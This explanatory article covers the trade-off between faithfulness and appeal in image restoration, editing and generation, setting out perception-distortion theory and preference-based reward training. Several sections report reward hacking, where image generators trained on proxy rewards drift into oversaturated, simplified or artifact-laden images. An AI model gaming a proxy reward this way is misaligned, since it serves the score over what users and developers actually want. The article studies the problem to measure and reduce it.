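# Faithfulness and appeal in generated images: professional limits on alteration and their lessons for AI training

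## What faithfulness and appeal mean for an image

Faithfulness is how closely an image matches what it should represent, which may be a scene in front of a camera, an earlier copy of the same picture, a written request, or the facts. Appeal is how much people like the image, which researchers measure by collecting people's choices and ratings or by building a model that predicts them. People who publish photographs professionally have long had to balance the two, and developers of image generators now face much the same problem when they decide what to reward in training.

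### One photograph, three edits

Suppose someone wants to print their photograph of a lakeside path at dusk and hang it on the wall. The photograph is too dark, there is a trash can on the grass, and the file is small because the owner cropped it from a wider shot.

Suppose the owner brightens the whole frame. This is a tonal change, which adjusts brightness, contrast or colour and leaves every object where it was. Almost every pixel value now differs from the camera's record, yet a viewer would draw the same conclusions about what stood beside the lake. Too much brightening turns a faintly clouded sky blank white and makes dusk start to look like mid-afternoon. Short of that, most people would probably prefer the brighter version and lose very little by it.

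Now suppose the owner erases the trash can. Engadget's *How to use the AI Clean Up tool in iOS 27* gives a can in the background of a landscape as an example of what Apple's phone software removes well. The software deletes the can and fills the hole with plausible grass. This content change alters perhaps one percent of the frame, far fewer pixels than the brightening, but unlike the brightening it leaves a viewer with a false belief about the place.

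How much that matters depends on what the picture is for. A column in Six Colors (2024), a site that covers Apple, defended the same tool because personal photographs are mostly mementos and "not courtroom evidence". It made an exception for photographs of car damage sent to an insurer.

Enlarging the file raises a different difficulty, because the missing detail was never in it. Going from 128 pixels on a side to 512 means producing sixteen pixels for every one in the original. Older methods interpolate between neighbouring pixels, which looks soft. A generative method uses what it has learned from other photographs to add crisp bark, ripples and leaves. Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026) point out in *VHA* that a single small image is compatible with many different large ones, so a convincing enlargement can still be wrong. If the can carried a label, the software may produce sharp lettering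 that spells something else. Invented detail is hard to catch, since shrinking the enlarged picture could return almost exactly the original file. Photoshop users can already choose how much detail is invented. Adobe's *Enhance image quality with Generative Upscale* (2025) describes one model that "preserves existing detail" and another that "adds new, creative detail".

All three edits make a better print, but they affect accuracy differently, and the effect doesn't depend on how much of the file changed.

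### Faithful to what?

In the lakeside example, "accuracy" meant accuracy about the lake. Other tasks need a different standard, and leaving it unstated causes much confusion. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model that has just read that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries would mark this wrong because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general questions would mark it right. Liu and colleagues argue that every such verdict presupposes a reference "world" to check claims against and a rule for which source takes precedence when two disagree. An output is in error if at least one of its claims is false in that world under that rule.

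Four tasks come up repeatedly in work on generative systems, and each has its own reference.

| Task | What the system receives | What the output should match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restoration, including enlargement | A small, noisy or damaged image | The source image, and the scene behind it |
| Editing | A source image and an instruction | The instruction where it applies, the source everywhere else |
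| Text-to-image generation | A written prompt | The prompt, and any facts it implies |
| Text answers | A question, sometimes with documents | The documents if the task depends on them, otherwise the facts |

In restoration, researchers can usually check the result because they made the damage themselves. They take a good photograph, shrink or blur it, and have software restore it. Ryou and colleagues define hallucination as a restored version losing or altering something in the original photograph, or adding something the original doesn't support. The owner of the lakeside picture has no larger photograph to check against, and can confirm only that the enlargement agrees with the small file. Even when the true image is available, the most realistic-looking restoration is generally, for mathematical reasons, not the one with the smallest average error.

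Faithfulness has two parts in image editing. The rating guide in *EditReward* (2025) covers both whether the software carried out the instruction fully and whether it left the rest of the source unaltered. These demands can conflict, and *MSRAMIE* (2026) treats this tension as inherent to the task because a more extensive edit may move the picture further from its source. It also takes judgment to decide which changes an instruction requires. If the instruction is to remove a trash can, its shadow should go too, even if the instruction doesn't mention it. *PreserveReward* (2026) therefore uses a scoring model to distinguish necessary changes from unintended ones based on both the instruction and the scene.

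Some developers prioritize certain demands by setting higher pass marks for them. *BluePixel* (2026) counts an edit as successful only if it scores at least 9 for following the instruction, 8 for consistency outside the edited region and 6 for visual quality. The lakeside photograph with the can removed could get top marks on such a test, but it would still be a false record of the lake.

An image generated from text has no original to misrepresent, so faithfulness has to mean matching the prompt. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way. It uses a language model to break each prompt into yes-or-no questions. A second model answers them from the image, and the score is the share of yes answers. The questions depend on one another, so if the prompt asks for a dragon and the picture contains none, a question about the dragon's colour automatically counts as a no.

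A prompt never describes the whole picture, so the generator has to invent details, and doing so is not in itself a fault. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a country road in an Impressionist style. Adding a woman or some flowers is a fair creative choice there, but it would spoil the picture for someone who had asked for a minimalist one.

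A prompt can also imply facts it doesn't state. A prompt for "a molecule of ethanol" doesn't list two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and an oxygen, but a picture without them is wrong. *FAGER* (Lim, Ham and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging images against such implied facts, but only those a viewer can verify from the picture, with reliable sources where necessary. One of its examples is the Statue of Liberty in 1890, which should be copper-brown because the green patina had not yet formed. It excludes conventions, so an image of a water molecule shouldn't lose marks because its oxygen isn't red. An image can also match its prompt but show something that couldn't be real. One image in *TerraVis* (2026) shows a boy leaping over a hurdle, as requested, but the fingers on one of his hands are distorted.

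The same split appears in text. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) separates faithfulness to a reference answer from factual correctness. An answer is unfaithful if any claim in it goes beyond what the reference supports, but it is incorrect only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific false claim. If the reference answer for the capital of Australia is "Canberra", the reply "Canberra, which lies inland" is correct, but a strict faithfulness check would reject it for the extra detail. The strict check is often suitable for document summaries but usually not for open questions.

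Private photographs can also be judged against their owner's memory, which no outsider can inspect. In *I'm happy even though it's not real* (Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026), twelve people edited their own pictures with a generative tool. They were guided by questions that included whether they would change anything to make the photo better match their memory of the event. The paper uses the term "felt memory" for edits that fit a person's subjective experience of an event. Such an edit may be sincere and still depart from what the camera recorded.

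### From preferences to a training score

A generative model is a neural network that learns the statistical patterns in a large collection of examples and produces new examples that resemble them. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states the goal as making the model's probability distribution match that of the data as closely as possible. Because this goal applies to the model's pictures collectively, a model could meet it perfectly and still produce the wrong picture for a given prompt or damaged photograph.

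Developers therefore often add a further stage of training that rewards outputs people prefer. Nobody can write a formula for a good picture, so developers collect comparisons in which a rater sees two images made from the same prompt and picks one. A second network, called a *reward model*, learns from many such choices to score any single image. Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained theirs on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public site where users submit prompts and vote on the results.

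The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r(x, c)$ for the score of image $x$ given prompt $c$. The probability that a rater prefers image $x_1$ to image $x_2$ is

$$P(x_1 \text{ preferred to } x_2) = \frac{e^{r(x_1,c)}}{e^{r(x_1,c)} + e^{r(x_2,c)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x_1,c) - r(x_2,c))}}$$

If two images have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being picked. A lead of 1 point raises an image's probability to about 73 percent, and a lead of 2 points raises it to about 88 percent. Only the difference counts, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability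 the model gave to the image the rater picked. It is about 0.13 if that image was 2 points ahead and about 2.13 if it was 2 points behind.

The formula assumes that preference depends on the separate merits of the two images and not on any interaction between them, as *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) explains. A more practical limitation is that a vote doesn't record the rater's reason. One rater may pick the image with the correct number of boats and the next may pick the one with the nicer sunset, but both votes go into the same single number.

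Reinforcement learning then uses this number to change the generator. In the version that Ban, Xie and colleagues use, the generator makes several images for one prompt, the reward model scores each, and the training procedure compares every score with the group's average. If four images score 2, 4, 4 and 6, the average is 4, so the procedure adjusts the generator to make images like the one that scored 6 more likely and images like the one that scored 2 less likely. The cycle repeats over thousands of prompts without anyone having to look at the images.

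A developer who cares about faithfulness as well can measure it separately, for example with the yes-or-no checklist, and combine the two. A *mixed reward* in its simplest form is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_A A + w_F F$$

Here $A$ is the appeal score, $F$ is the fidelity score, and the weights $w_A$ and $w_F$ set how much each counts. Suppose one image scores 0.9 for appeal and 0.5 for fidelity, while another scores 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights of 0.5, the more faithful image has the higher total, 0.75 to 0.70. With weights of 0.7 on appeal and 0.3 on fidelity, the more appealing image does, 0.78 to 0.69. The weights determine how large a gain in appeal is needed to offset a given loss of fidelity. A large enough gain always offsets the loss, provided the appeal score has room to rise.

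Other combinations don't allow that. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) multiplies an appeal term by a measure of how well the image matches the prompt, and sets the whole reward to zero if the match falls below a threshold, which acts as a fidelity floor.

Whatever the combination, the score is a substitute for the qualities it is meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes *reward hacking* as optimizing an imperfect substitute for the true reward and doing poorly by the true reward as a result. It calls a substitute "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to images, where each available reward covers only part of what makes a picture good.

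Not every loss of faithfulness is hacking, though. If raters prefer the lake without the trash can, a reward model that scores the cleaned-up picture higher has predicted their preference correctly. If the developer wanted an accurate record, the mistake was to ask raters only which picture they preferred, and predicting their answers better wouldn't fix it.

### Why the professions are relevant

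A prize jury that compares photographs and picks the most striking one does roughly what Arena's voters do. Picture editors choose the frame that will hold a reader, researchers have reason to want a clean-looking figure, and estate agents use photographs to attract buyers. All of them are under pressure to make images appealing, but they also owe their audience some accuracy. Their professions have had to set out in advance which alterations are acceptable, often by treating content changes more strictly than tonal ones. World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation*, the rules for its 2026 photojournalism contest, would let the lakeside photographer brighten the picture within limits, but not erase the can or enlarge the file with a generative tool.

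A photographer or laboratory can often give a checker a reference original, meaning the earliest available record, such as the camera file or the uncropped image of a gel. Restoration and editing software starts from a source image that can serve a similar purpose, but for the dragon in the library the checker has only the prompt.

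## Why the most realistic restoration is not the most accurate

Suppose a small, noisy photograph shows a thin dark twig against a pale sky, and the file leaves two positions for the twig equally likely, a few pixels apart. Restoration software could pick one position and draw a sharp twig there. Along any row of pixels, it would be exactly right half the time. Otherwise it would be wrong at two pixels, the one where it drew the twig and the one where the twig really was. The software could instead draw a half-dark twig in both positions. If a full step from light to dark counts as 1 and each error is squared, the sharp twig has a total error of 0 or 2 per row, an average of 1, while the two half-dark twigs always have a total error of 0.5. Drawing both halves the average error, but a pair of faint twigs looks less realistic than one sharp twig. Enlarging a photograph involves a great many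 of these choices, and software that averages the possibilities every time produces a blur.

### Measuring accuracy and realism separately

In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved that this conflict also arises with measures of error other than squared error, whichever software is used. In their setting, a true image $X$ comes from the distribution $p_X$ of natural images, and $Y$ is a degraded version of it that may be small, blurred or noisy. The software receives only $Y$ and produces an estimate $\hat{X}$ of the true image, possibly using randomness. They assume that $Y$ doesn't fully determine $X$.

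*Distortion* is the average difference between the estimate and the truth:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X, \hat{X})]$$

Here $\Delta$ can be any nonnegative measure that is zero for identical images. Squared error is the usual choice, but other measures compare local structure, or features that a neural network extracts from each image.

*Perceptual quality* doesn't involve the original at all. Imagine a judge who sees one image at a time, half of them real photographs and half of them outputs, and has to say which is which. The best possible judge succeeds with probability

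$$p_{\text{success}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\, d_{TV}(p_X, p_{\hat{X}})$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they never overlap. At a distance of 0.4 the judge is right 70 percent of the time, and at 0 the judge can only guess. Blau and Michaeli allow other divergences $d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}})$ in its place, as long as the value is zero for identical distributions and positive otherwise. A lower value means more realistic output.

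Software could easily achieve perfect realism on its own by ignoring $Y$ and returning random photographs from an archive, because no judge could tell them from other real photographs.

### The perception-distortion function

The *perception-distortion function* gives the best realism available to any method whose average distortion is at most $D$:

$$P(D) = \min_{\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X, \hat{X})] \,\le\, D} d(p_X, p_{\hat{X}})$$

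The minimum runs over every method that works from $Y$ alone.

This function never increases as $D$ grows. Any method that meets a strict limit on distortion also meets a looser one, so loosening the limit can only add options.

The curve is also convex if the divergence is convex in its second argument, which means that mixing two output distributions never gives a larger divergence than the weighted average of their separate divergences. Tossing a coin before each image to choose between two methods on the curve gives a combined method with the average of their distortions and an even mixture of their output distributions. Under this condition, the combined method's divergence is no greater than the average of the two, so the curve can't rise above the straight line between them. Total variation and most other common divergences satisfy the condition. Without it, the curve still never increases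 but may not be convex.

Because the tradeoff between accuracy and realism is convex, a method that is already very good on one measure loses a lot on the other for a small further gain.

A curve that never increases could still be flat, in which case accuracy and realism would not conflict. Blau and Michaeli also asked whether a better distortion measure would make the most accurate method realistic too. They found that this can happen for a particular kind of image and damage, but that when the most accurate method is unique, it may no longer be realistic after an arbitrarily small change to the problem. When several methods tie for the lowest distortion, at least one of them has unrealistic outputs.

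Their experiment with handwritten digits shows how this can happen even without blurring. They mixed 54,000 digit images with 5,400 blank ones, added noise, and restored each image by choosing the single most probable original. This rule never averages, so every output is a valid image. But the blanks are all identical while the digits all differ, so when the noise is heavy, the most probable original is a blank. As the noise rose, blanks came to dominate the outputs, far exceeding their share of the originals, even though each restoration looked fine by itself.

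Perfect realism never requires more than twice the lowest possible squared error, an increase of 3 decibels on the logarithmic scale that engineers use. Posterior sampling achieves perfect realism within this limit by drawing at random from the images that could have produced $Y$, in proportion to their probability. For the twig, it picks one of the two positions, which gives an error of 1, compared with 0.5 for the hedge.

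Blau and Michaeli then compared 16 algorithms that enlarge images fourfold on BSD100, a standard set of test photographs. They scored realism with NIQE, a program that estimates how far an image departs from the statistics of natural photographs, and scored distortion with six different measures. On all six, no algorithm combined high accuracy with high realism, and among those that came closest, the more realistic ones had worse distortion. The most realistic methods had a root-mean-square error nearly 1.41 times the lowest, which is close to the theoretical doubling in squared error. The tradeoff tended to be milder for distortion measures that capture the meaning of an image.

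The claim that a region is unreachable is supported by the proof, since testing sixteen algorithms can't establish it and NIQE is only a proxy for the divergence in the theorem. The plots suggest that working systems had come close enough to the limit for it to matter. Further from the limit, a better algorithm can improve both scores at once.

Developers can choose during training how much accuracy to trade for realism. One common method trains a second network to tell the restorer's outputs from real photographs, and trains the restorer to minimize distortion plus a weighted penalty for being detectable. When Blau and Michaeli raised the weight from 0 to 0.3 on noisy digits, the outputs went from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate. Like the mixed reward $w_A A + w_F F$, this objective is a weighted sum, but with realism in place of appeal.

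### An example with a single number

A problem with one unknown value can show the conflict between realism and accuracy. Let $X$ be how much brighter or darker a pixel is than its surroundings, and let it follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The variance represents the strength of the texture in the picture. The camera adds independent noise that also follows a bell curve with variance 1, so the observation $Y$ has variance 2.

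| Method | Output | Variance of outputs | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the observation alone | $Y$ | 2 | 1.0 |
| Best estimate | $Y/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rescaled estimate | $Y/\sqrt{2}$ | 1 | 0.586 |
| Random plausible answer | $Y/2$ plus fresh noise of variance 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Ignore the observation | A random draw from $p_X$ | 1 | 2.0 |

The best estimate halves the observation because, on average, half of any departure from zero is noise. The estimates have a variance of 0.5, compared with 1 for the real values, so the restored picture has only about 71 percent of the real contrast. This loss of contrast is a simple form of blur, and it makes grass, skin and brickwork look too flat.

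Multiplying the best estimate by $\sqrt{2}$ restores the variance to 1. The error is the sum of the variances of the output and the truth minus twice their covariance, or $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.707 = 0.586$, which is 17 percent higher than the best estimate's error. In an image, this is like turning up the contrast of the smoothed picture until its texture is as strong as in a real photograph. The texture stays where the camera recorded it, but the remaining noise gets stronger along with the signal.

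The random answer also has the right variance, but only because it adds texture that the camera never recorded. Given the observation, the truth and the output are two independent draws from the same distribution, so the error is twice the minimum. Running the software again gives a different picture, and the two pictures differ from each other as much as each differs from the truth. The untouched observation has the same error, but a viewer can see its noise, while the random answer looks clean.

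If the observation is 2, the best estimate is 1 and the rescaled estimate is 1.41. The random answer and the truth each fall between about 0.3 and 1.7 two times in three.

### A formula for the cost of realism

Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact shape of the curve for one pair of measures. Distortion is squared error, and realism is the Wasserstein-2 distance. That distance pairs up the members of two distributions so that the partners differ as little as possible, then takes the root-mean-square difference between partners. The lowest error available at a distance of at most $P$ from real images is

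$$D(P) = D^* + \left(\max\{0,\; P^* - P\}\right)^2$$

where $D^*$ is the error of the most accurate method and $P^*$ is the distance between its outputs and real images. The formula holds for any distribution of images and any kind of damage, provided the means and variances are finite. Everything specific to the problem enters through those two numbers.

In the example, $D^*$ is 0.5. For two bell curves with the same average, the Wasserstein-2 distance is the difference between their standard deviations, so $P^* = 1 - 0.707 = 0.293$. Perfect realism means $P = 0$, and the formula then gives an error of $0.5 + 0.293^2 = 0.586$. The rescaled estimate has this same error, so it is the most accurate perfectly realistic method here. The random answer is equally realistic by this measure, but its error is much higher, at 1.0.

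Because error grows with the square of the gain in realism, the first steps away from the most accurate method add little error. Closing half the gap in realism raises the error from 0.5 to only 0.521, a quarter of the full increase. Freirich and colleagues also showed that averaging the outputs of the most accurate method and the best perfectly realistic one can reach any point on the curve. On BSD100, they blended EDSR, an accurate enlarger, with ESRGAN, a realistic one. The blends came closer to the estimated optimum than the 12 existing algorithms they evaluated. One blend had almost the same root-mean-square error as an older method, 18.15 against 18.09, and scored better for realism. They could only estimate the optimum, because they had to treat EDSR as the most accurate method possible. Later work, including *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) and *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal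 in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (2026), uses the same result to move along the curve with newer generative models.

The rescaled estimate understates the error that realism often adds, because rescaling only works when the estimate isn't zero. In a fourfold enlargement, some of the fine detail has left no trace in the small file. The best estimate of such a detail is zero, with an error of 1, and increasing the contrast leaves it at zero. To produce texture, the software has to make up a value at random, which raises the error to 2. Freirich and colleagues reach the same conclusion for bell-curve signals, where the optimal method needs randomness whenever the input has fewer dimensions than the output.

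### Uncertainty as a cost of realism

The rescaled estimate passes the realism test only because the judge never sees the input. A judge who knew that the observation was 2 would expect real values to vary around 1, and would notice that the software returned 1.41 every time. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) uses this stricter test, comparing the distribution of outputs with the distribution of true images separately for each input and averaging the divergence over inputs. In the example, only the random answer is perfectly realistic by that standard.

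They also replace squared error with uncertainty, meaning the spread of the error once the input is known. Their measure is entropy power. For an image with $d$ values and an error $E = \hat{X} - X$, it is

$$N(E \mid Y) = \frac{1}{2\pi e}\, e^{\frac{2}{d} h(E \mid Y)}$$

where $h$ is the entropy of the error given the input. For a single bell curve, entropy power is just the variance. The *inherent uncertainty* of a problem, $N(X \mid Y)$, is the same quantity for the true image, and measures how much the damage has left open. It is 0.5 in the example.

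Cohen and colleagues proved that the lowest possible uncertainty $U(P)$ at a divergence of at most $P$ obeys

$$\eta(P)\, N(X \mid Y) \;\le\; U(P) \;\le\; \eta(P)\, N(X_G \mid Y)$$

where $X_G$ is a bell-curve variable with the same covariance as the real images. When they measure realism with the Rényi divergence of order one half, the factor is

$$\eta(P) = 2e^{2P/d} - \sqrt{\left(2e^{2P/d} - 1\right)^2 - 1}$$

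The factor that multiplies the inherent uncertainty is close to 1 when the outputs are far from realistic and reaches 2 when they are perfectly realistic. It is about 1.40 at a divergence of 0.1 per image value and about 1.75 at 0.01. The error of a perfectly realistic method is therefore at least twice the inherent uncertainty. In the example, the two bounds coincide and give exactly 1.0, the error of the random answer. The factor depends on the total divergence $P$ divided by the number of image values $d$, so the same total divergence puts a large image closer to the full doubling than a small one. Cohen and colleagues also show that uncertainty sets a lower limit on the average squared error of unbiased methods, which leads back to Blau and Michaeli's tradeoff.

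Their main experiment again used fourfold enlargement on BSD100. The methods ranged from EDSR and ESRGAN to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in steps. Three recent quality-scoring models rated realism. No method combined low uncertainty with high realism, and among the methods that came closest, a modest gain in realism came with a steep rise in uncertainty. Methods with higher uncertainty also did worse on all three distortion measures. Diffusion models that filled in missing parts of pictures showed a similar pattern.

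Cohen and colleagues use uncertainty to measure invented detail, but a program can invent detail without adding uncertainty. Entropy ignores a constant offset, so if a program turned a certain blurred patch into the same wrong digit every time, the invented digit would add no uncertainty in this sense. The experiments partly avoid this problem by accident. Entropy is very hard to estimate for whole images, so Cohen and colleagues used an upper bound based on the covariance of the errors. Each test input has only one true image, so the calculation presumably pools errors across images, and consistent mistakes would then count too. The plots are therefore good evidence that realistic methods make larger and more varied errors, but weaker evidence for the exact theorem.

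### How much the input leaves open

All of these costs shrink as the input becomes more informative. In the one-number example, only the strength of the noise has to change:

| Noise variance | Lowest possible error | Lowest error with perfect realism | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.093 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.586 | 17% |
| 9 | 0.900 | 1.368 | 52% |

When an image has very little noise, the most accurate restoration already looks almost real. When the noise is overwhelming, making the restoration look real nearly doubles its error, because almost everything in a realistic picture has to be made up. Greatly enlarging a poor photograph is therefore much riskier than lightly cleaning up a good one, even with the same software.

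These are averages, and someone who relies on a particular image may care more about the worst case. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) consider the gap between the two most different realistic images that could have produced the same input. The largest such gap over all inputs limits how big a false detail can be, as long as the software returns realistic images that agree with the input. Developers can estimate the gap from a model of the recording process and a collection of realistic images, without knowing the true picture. If the gap is large, they can remove the risk of invented detail by improving the recording but not by improving the network. Iagaru and colleagues also prove that any method that agrees with the input and gives nearly the same answer each time will produce some small false details. They tested the approach on handwritten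 digits, satellite images and medical scans.

In compression, the developer chooses how much information about the original image to keep. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes the resulting three-way tradeoff between file size, distortion and realism. According to *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* (2026), perfect realism exactly doubles the lowest squared error possible at a given file size, unless the compressor and decompressor share a source of random numbers. In restoration, doubling was only the upper limit. *Training-Free Rate-Distortion-Perception Traversal With Diffusion* (2026) notes that some results for restoration don't carry over directly to compression. A larger file still makes a perfectly realistic image more accurate, because it reduces the error that realism doubles.

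### Realism and what people like

In these theorems, "perceptual quality" is a distance between two distributions, not a measure of viewers' responses. *A Synonymous Variational Perspective on the Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2026) notes that researchers adopted this definition as a modelling assumption rather than deriving it from first principles. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, considers an image realistic if it is a plausible sample from the relevant distribution, as judged by an idealized observer rather than by human taste.

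Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025), in *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism*, object that a divergence describes a whole collection of outputs, while people look at single images. A person quickly spots a malformed hand but couldn't tell that a system was drawing all its pictures from a very large fixed set, which a strict divergence would penalize. Hamdi and colleagues replace the divergence with a critic that scores individual images or small batches. In compression, this removes the need for shared random numbers unless the batches are impractically large, but the tradeoff between file size and distortion remains the same. Hamdi and Gündüz (2026) include this approach in *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination*, their survey of newer definitions of realism.

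People's choices between images show the difference between realism and liking. Su, Rocafort and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Perception Gap in Image Super-Resolution Evaluation*, ran a controlled study with seven enlargement models and 312 scenes. Participants saw two versions of a scene side by side and picked the one with better perceptual quality. The candidates included the true photographs, and at least 15 people judged each pair.

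Participants tended to prefer images that scored lower on two standard measures of accuracy. Rank correlations with preference ranged from −0.22 to −0.35 for SSIM, which compares local structure, and from −0.08 to −0.36 for PSNR, which is based on squared error. On an older benchmark of early enlargement methods, the correlation for SSIM was +0.95. This fits Blau and Michaeli's account, in which accuracy and realism can improve together until methods get close to the limit.

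The true photographs had the highest average score, but in the two oldest test sets, at least one model's output ranked above the true photograph for more than half the scenes. This suggests that people were not judging on realism alone. Su and colleagues attribute the result to the quality of the originals, some of which are soft or noisy. Viewers may well prefer a cleaner picture than the camera took, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn to score such pictures higher too.

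Participants didn't accept every invention. In one scene, a model turned a patch of white cloud into a seagull's wing, and this small error strongly affected their judgments. Automatic scores can miss such mistakes because, as *HalluGen* (2025) notes, even learned similarity measures average errors over the whole image. Participants could object to the wing because it looked out of place, but a false detail that suited the scene would have given them much less reason to mark the picture down.

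## How rewards for human preference change image generators

A person who picks one of two pictures often has only a mild preference. A reward model trained on many such choices scores hundreds of images at every step of the generator's training, and each step moves the generator slightly towards whatever scored well. Over many steps, mild preferences can become strong tendencies in the generator, even when they have nothing to do with the prompt.

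### One step of training

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, describe a run on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator. Each step takes 32 prompts, and the generator makes 18 images for each prompt from different random noise, which gives 576 images. A reward model scores them all. The procedure then converts each score $r_i$ into an *advantage*, which measures how the image did against the others made from the same prompt:

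$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

For the earlier example of four images that score 2, 4, 4 and 6, the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The update then makes the denoising steps that produced each image more or less likely according to that image's advantage. The calculation does not depend on why the 6 scored well.

With nothing to hold it back, the loop would push the generator towards the highest-scoring picture it could find, however odd. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, so that the trained model $\pi$ maximizes

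$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,c)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when both models produce every picture with the same probability, and it grows as they drift apart. The weight $\beta$ sets how much drift costs. For a given prompt, the best possible solution is

$$\pi^*(x \mid c) \propto \pi_0(x \mid c)\, e^{r(x,c)/\beta}$$

If the starting model produces two pictures of a sunset equally often and the more colourful one scores 0.5 higher, the Bradley-Terry model implies that about 62 percent of raters prefer the colourful one. With $\beta = 1$, the trained generator would produce the two pictures in the same proportion, 62 to 38. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would produce the colourful picture $e^5$, or about 148, times as often as the pale one, so the pale one would almost never appear even though 38 percent of raters preferred it. Real training runs may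 stop well short of this optimum, but they move towards it.

Some methods adjust the generator directly from the reward model's score, without comparing images within a group. The reward model is a neural network, so software can calculate how the score would change with each small change to the image and use that to adjust the generator. This is usually faster, but the adjustments also reflect any quirks in the reward model even more precisely.

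### One generator, four rewards

Hong and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro with four rewards. The first was HPS (Human Preference Score), made by further training CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, on people's choices between images. The second was Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are in the picture. The third, ORM, was a language model with vision that judges whether an image matches its prompt. The fourth combined HPS and the detector. Hong and colleagues ran the training for about 3,000 steps and tracked the images with a range of other scores.

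Each run mainly improved the kind of score it trained on. Training on HPS raised the HPS and aesthetic scores but lowered the detector and prompt-matching scores. Shortly after step 1,200 the scores began to collapse, and the published curves stop there. Training on the detector or ORM steadily raised prompt-related scores but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and a measure of technical quality. Three other measures that might have shown a general improvement did not rise consistently under any reward. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains.

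The changes in the images fit these curves. HPS training produced striking backgrounds and vivid colours, and eventually oversaturated images with less accurate objects. Adding the detector didn't remove the saturation. Training on the detector or ORM alone produced simpler scenes built around a central object, with less variety and realism. A detector can easily recognize one large, obvious object in a plain picture, so the fidelity reward, like HPS, can be raised in ways that make images worse.

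All four rewards also led to structural errors, which Hong and colleagues call artifacts. Tennis rackets bent in impossible ways, limbs appeared twice, and in one image a human body merged with a bear's head. To see why training hadn't removed such errors, the researchers collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, and people had judged one free of artifacts and the other flawed.

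HPS gave the sound image the higher score in 108 of the 202 pairs, or 53 percent, which is too close to half to distinguish from chance. Two other quality scores did worse than chance, with 84 and 80 correct. The detector and ORM gave both images the same score in more than 70 percent of pairs, presumably because both images contained the right objects. ImageReward, the best of the existing reward models, got 133 right. These results mean that the scores do little to penalize an artifact that comes with brighter colours or a more recognizable object, not that the rewards push generators towards artifacts.

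Hong and colleagues' own remedy, ArtifactReward, scored the sound image higher in 161 pairs. Its score is the probability that an existing vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains artifacts. They left the model unchanged and used software to reword the question repeatedly, with about 200 labelled images to find cases that the current wording got wrong. The final version includes a list of things to look for, such as blending errors and odd lighting, and an instruction to ignore deliberate style.

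They then added ArtifactReward to training and tested the results on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require some general knowledge. For example, the prompt "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scores each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality.

| Janus-Pro size | Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic |
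| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| 1 billion | HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| 1 billion | HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| 1 billion | HPS + detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 |
| 7 billion | None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| 7 billion | HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| 7 billion | HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| 7 billion | HPS + detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

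HPS training raised the small model's consistency, even though its detector and prompt-matching scores fell. These results can differ because the detector checks for particular objects, while GPT-4o judges whether the whole picture shows what the prompt meant. The small model also drew so poorly at first that almost any improvement may have made its subjects easier to recognize.

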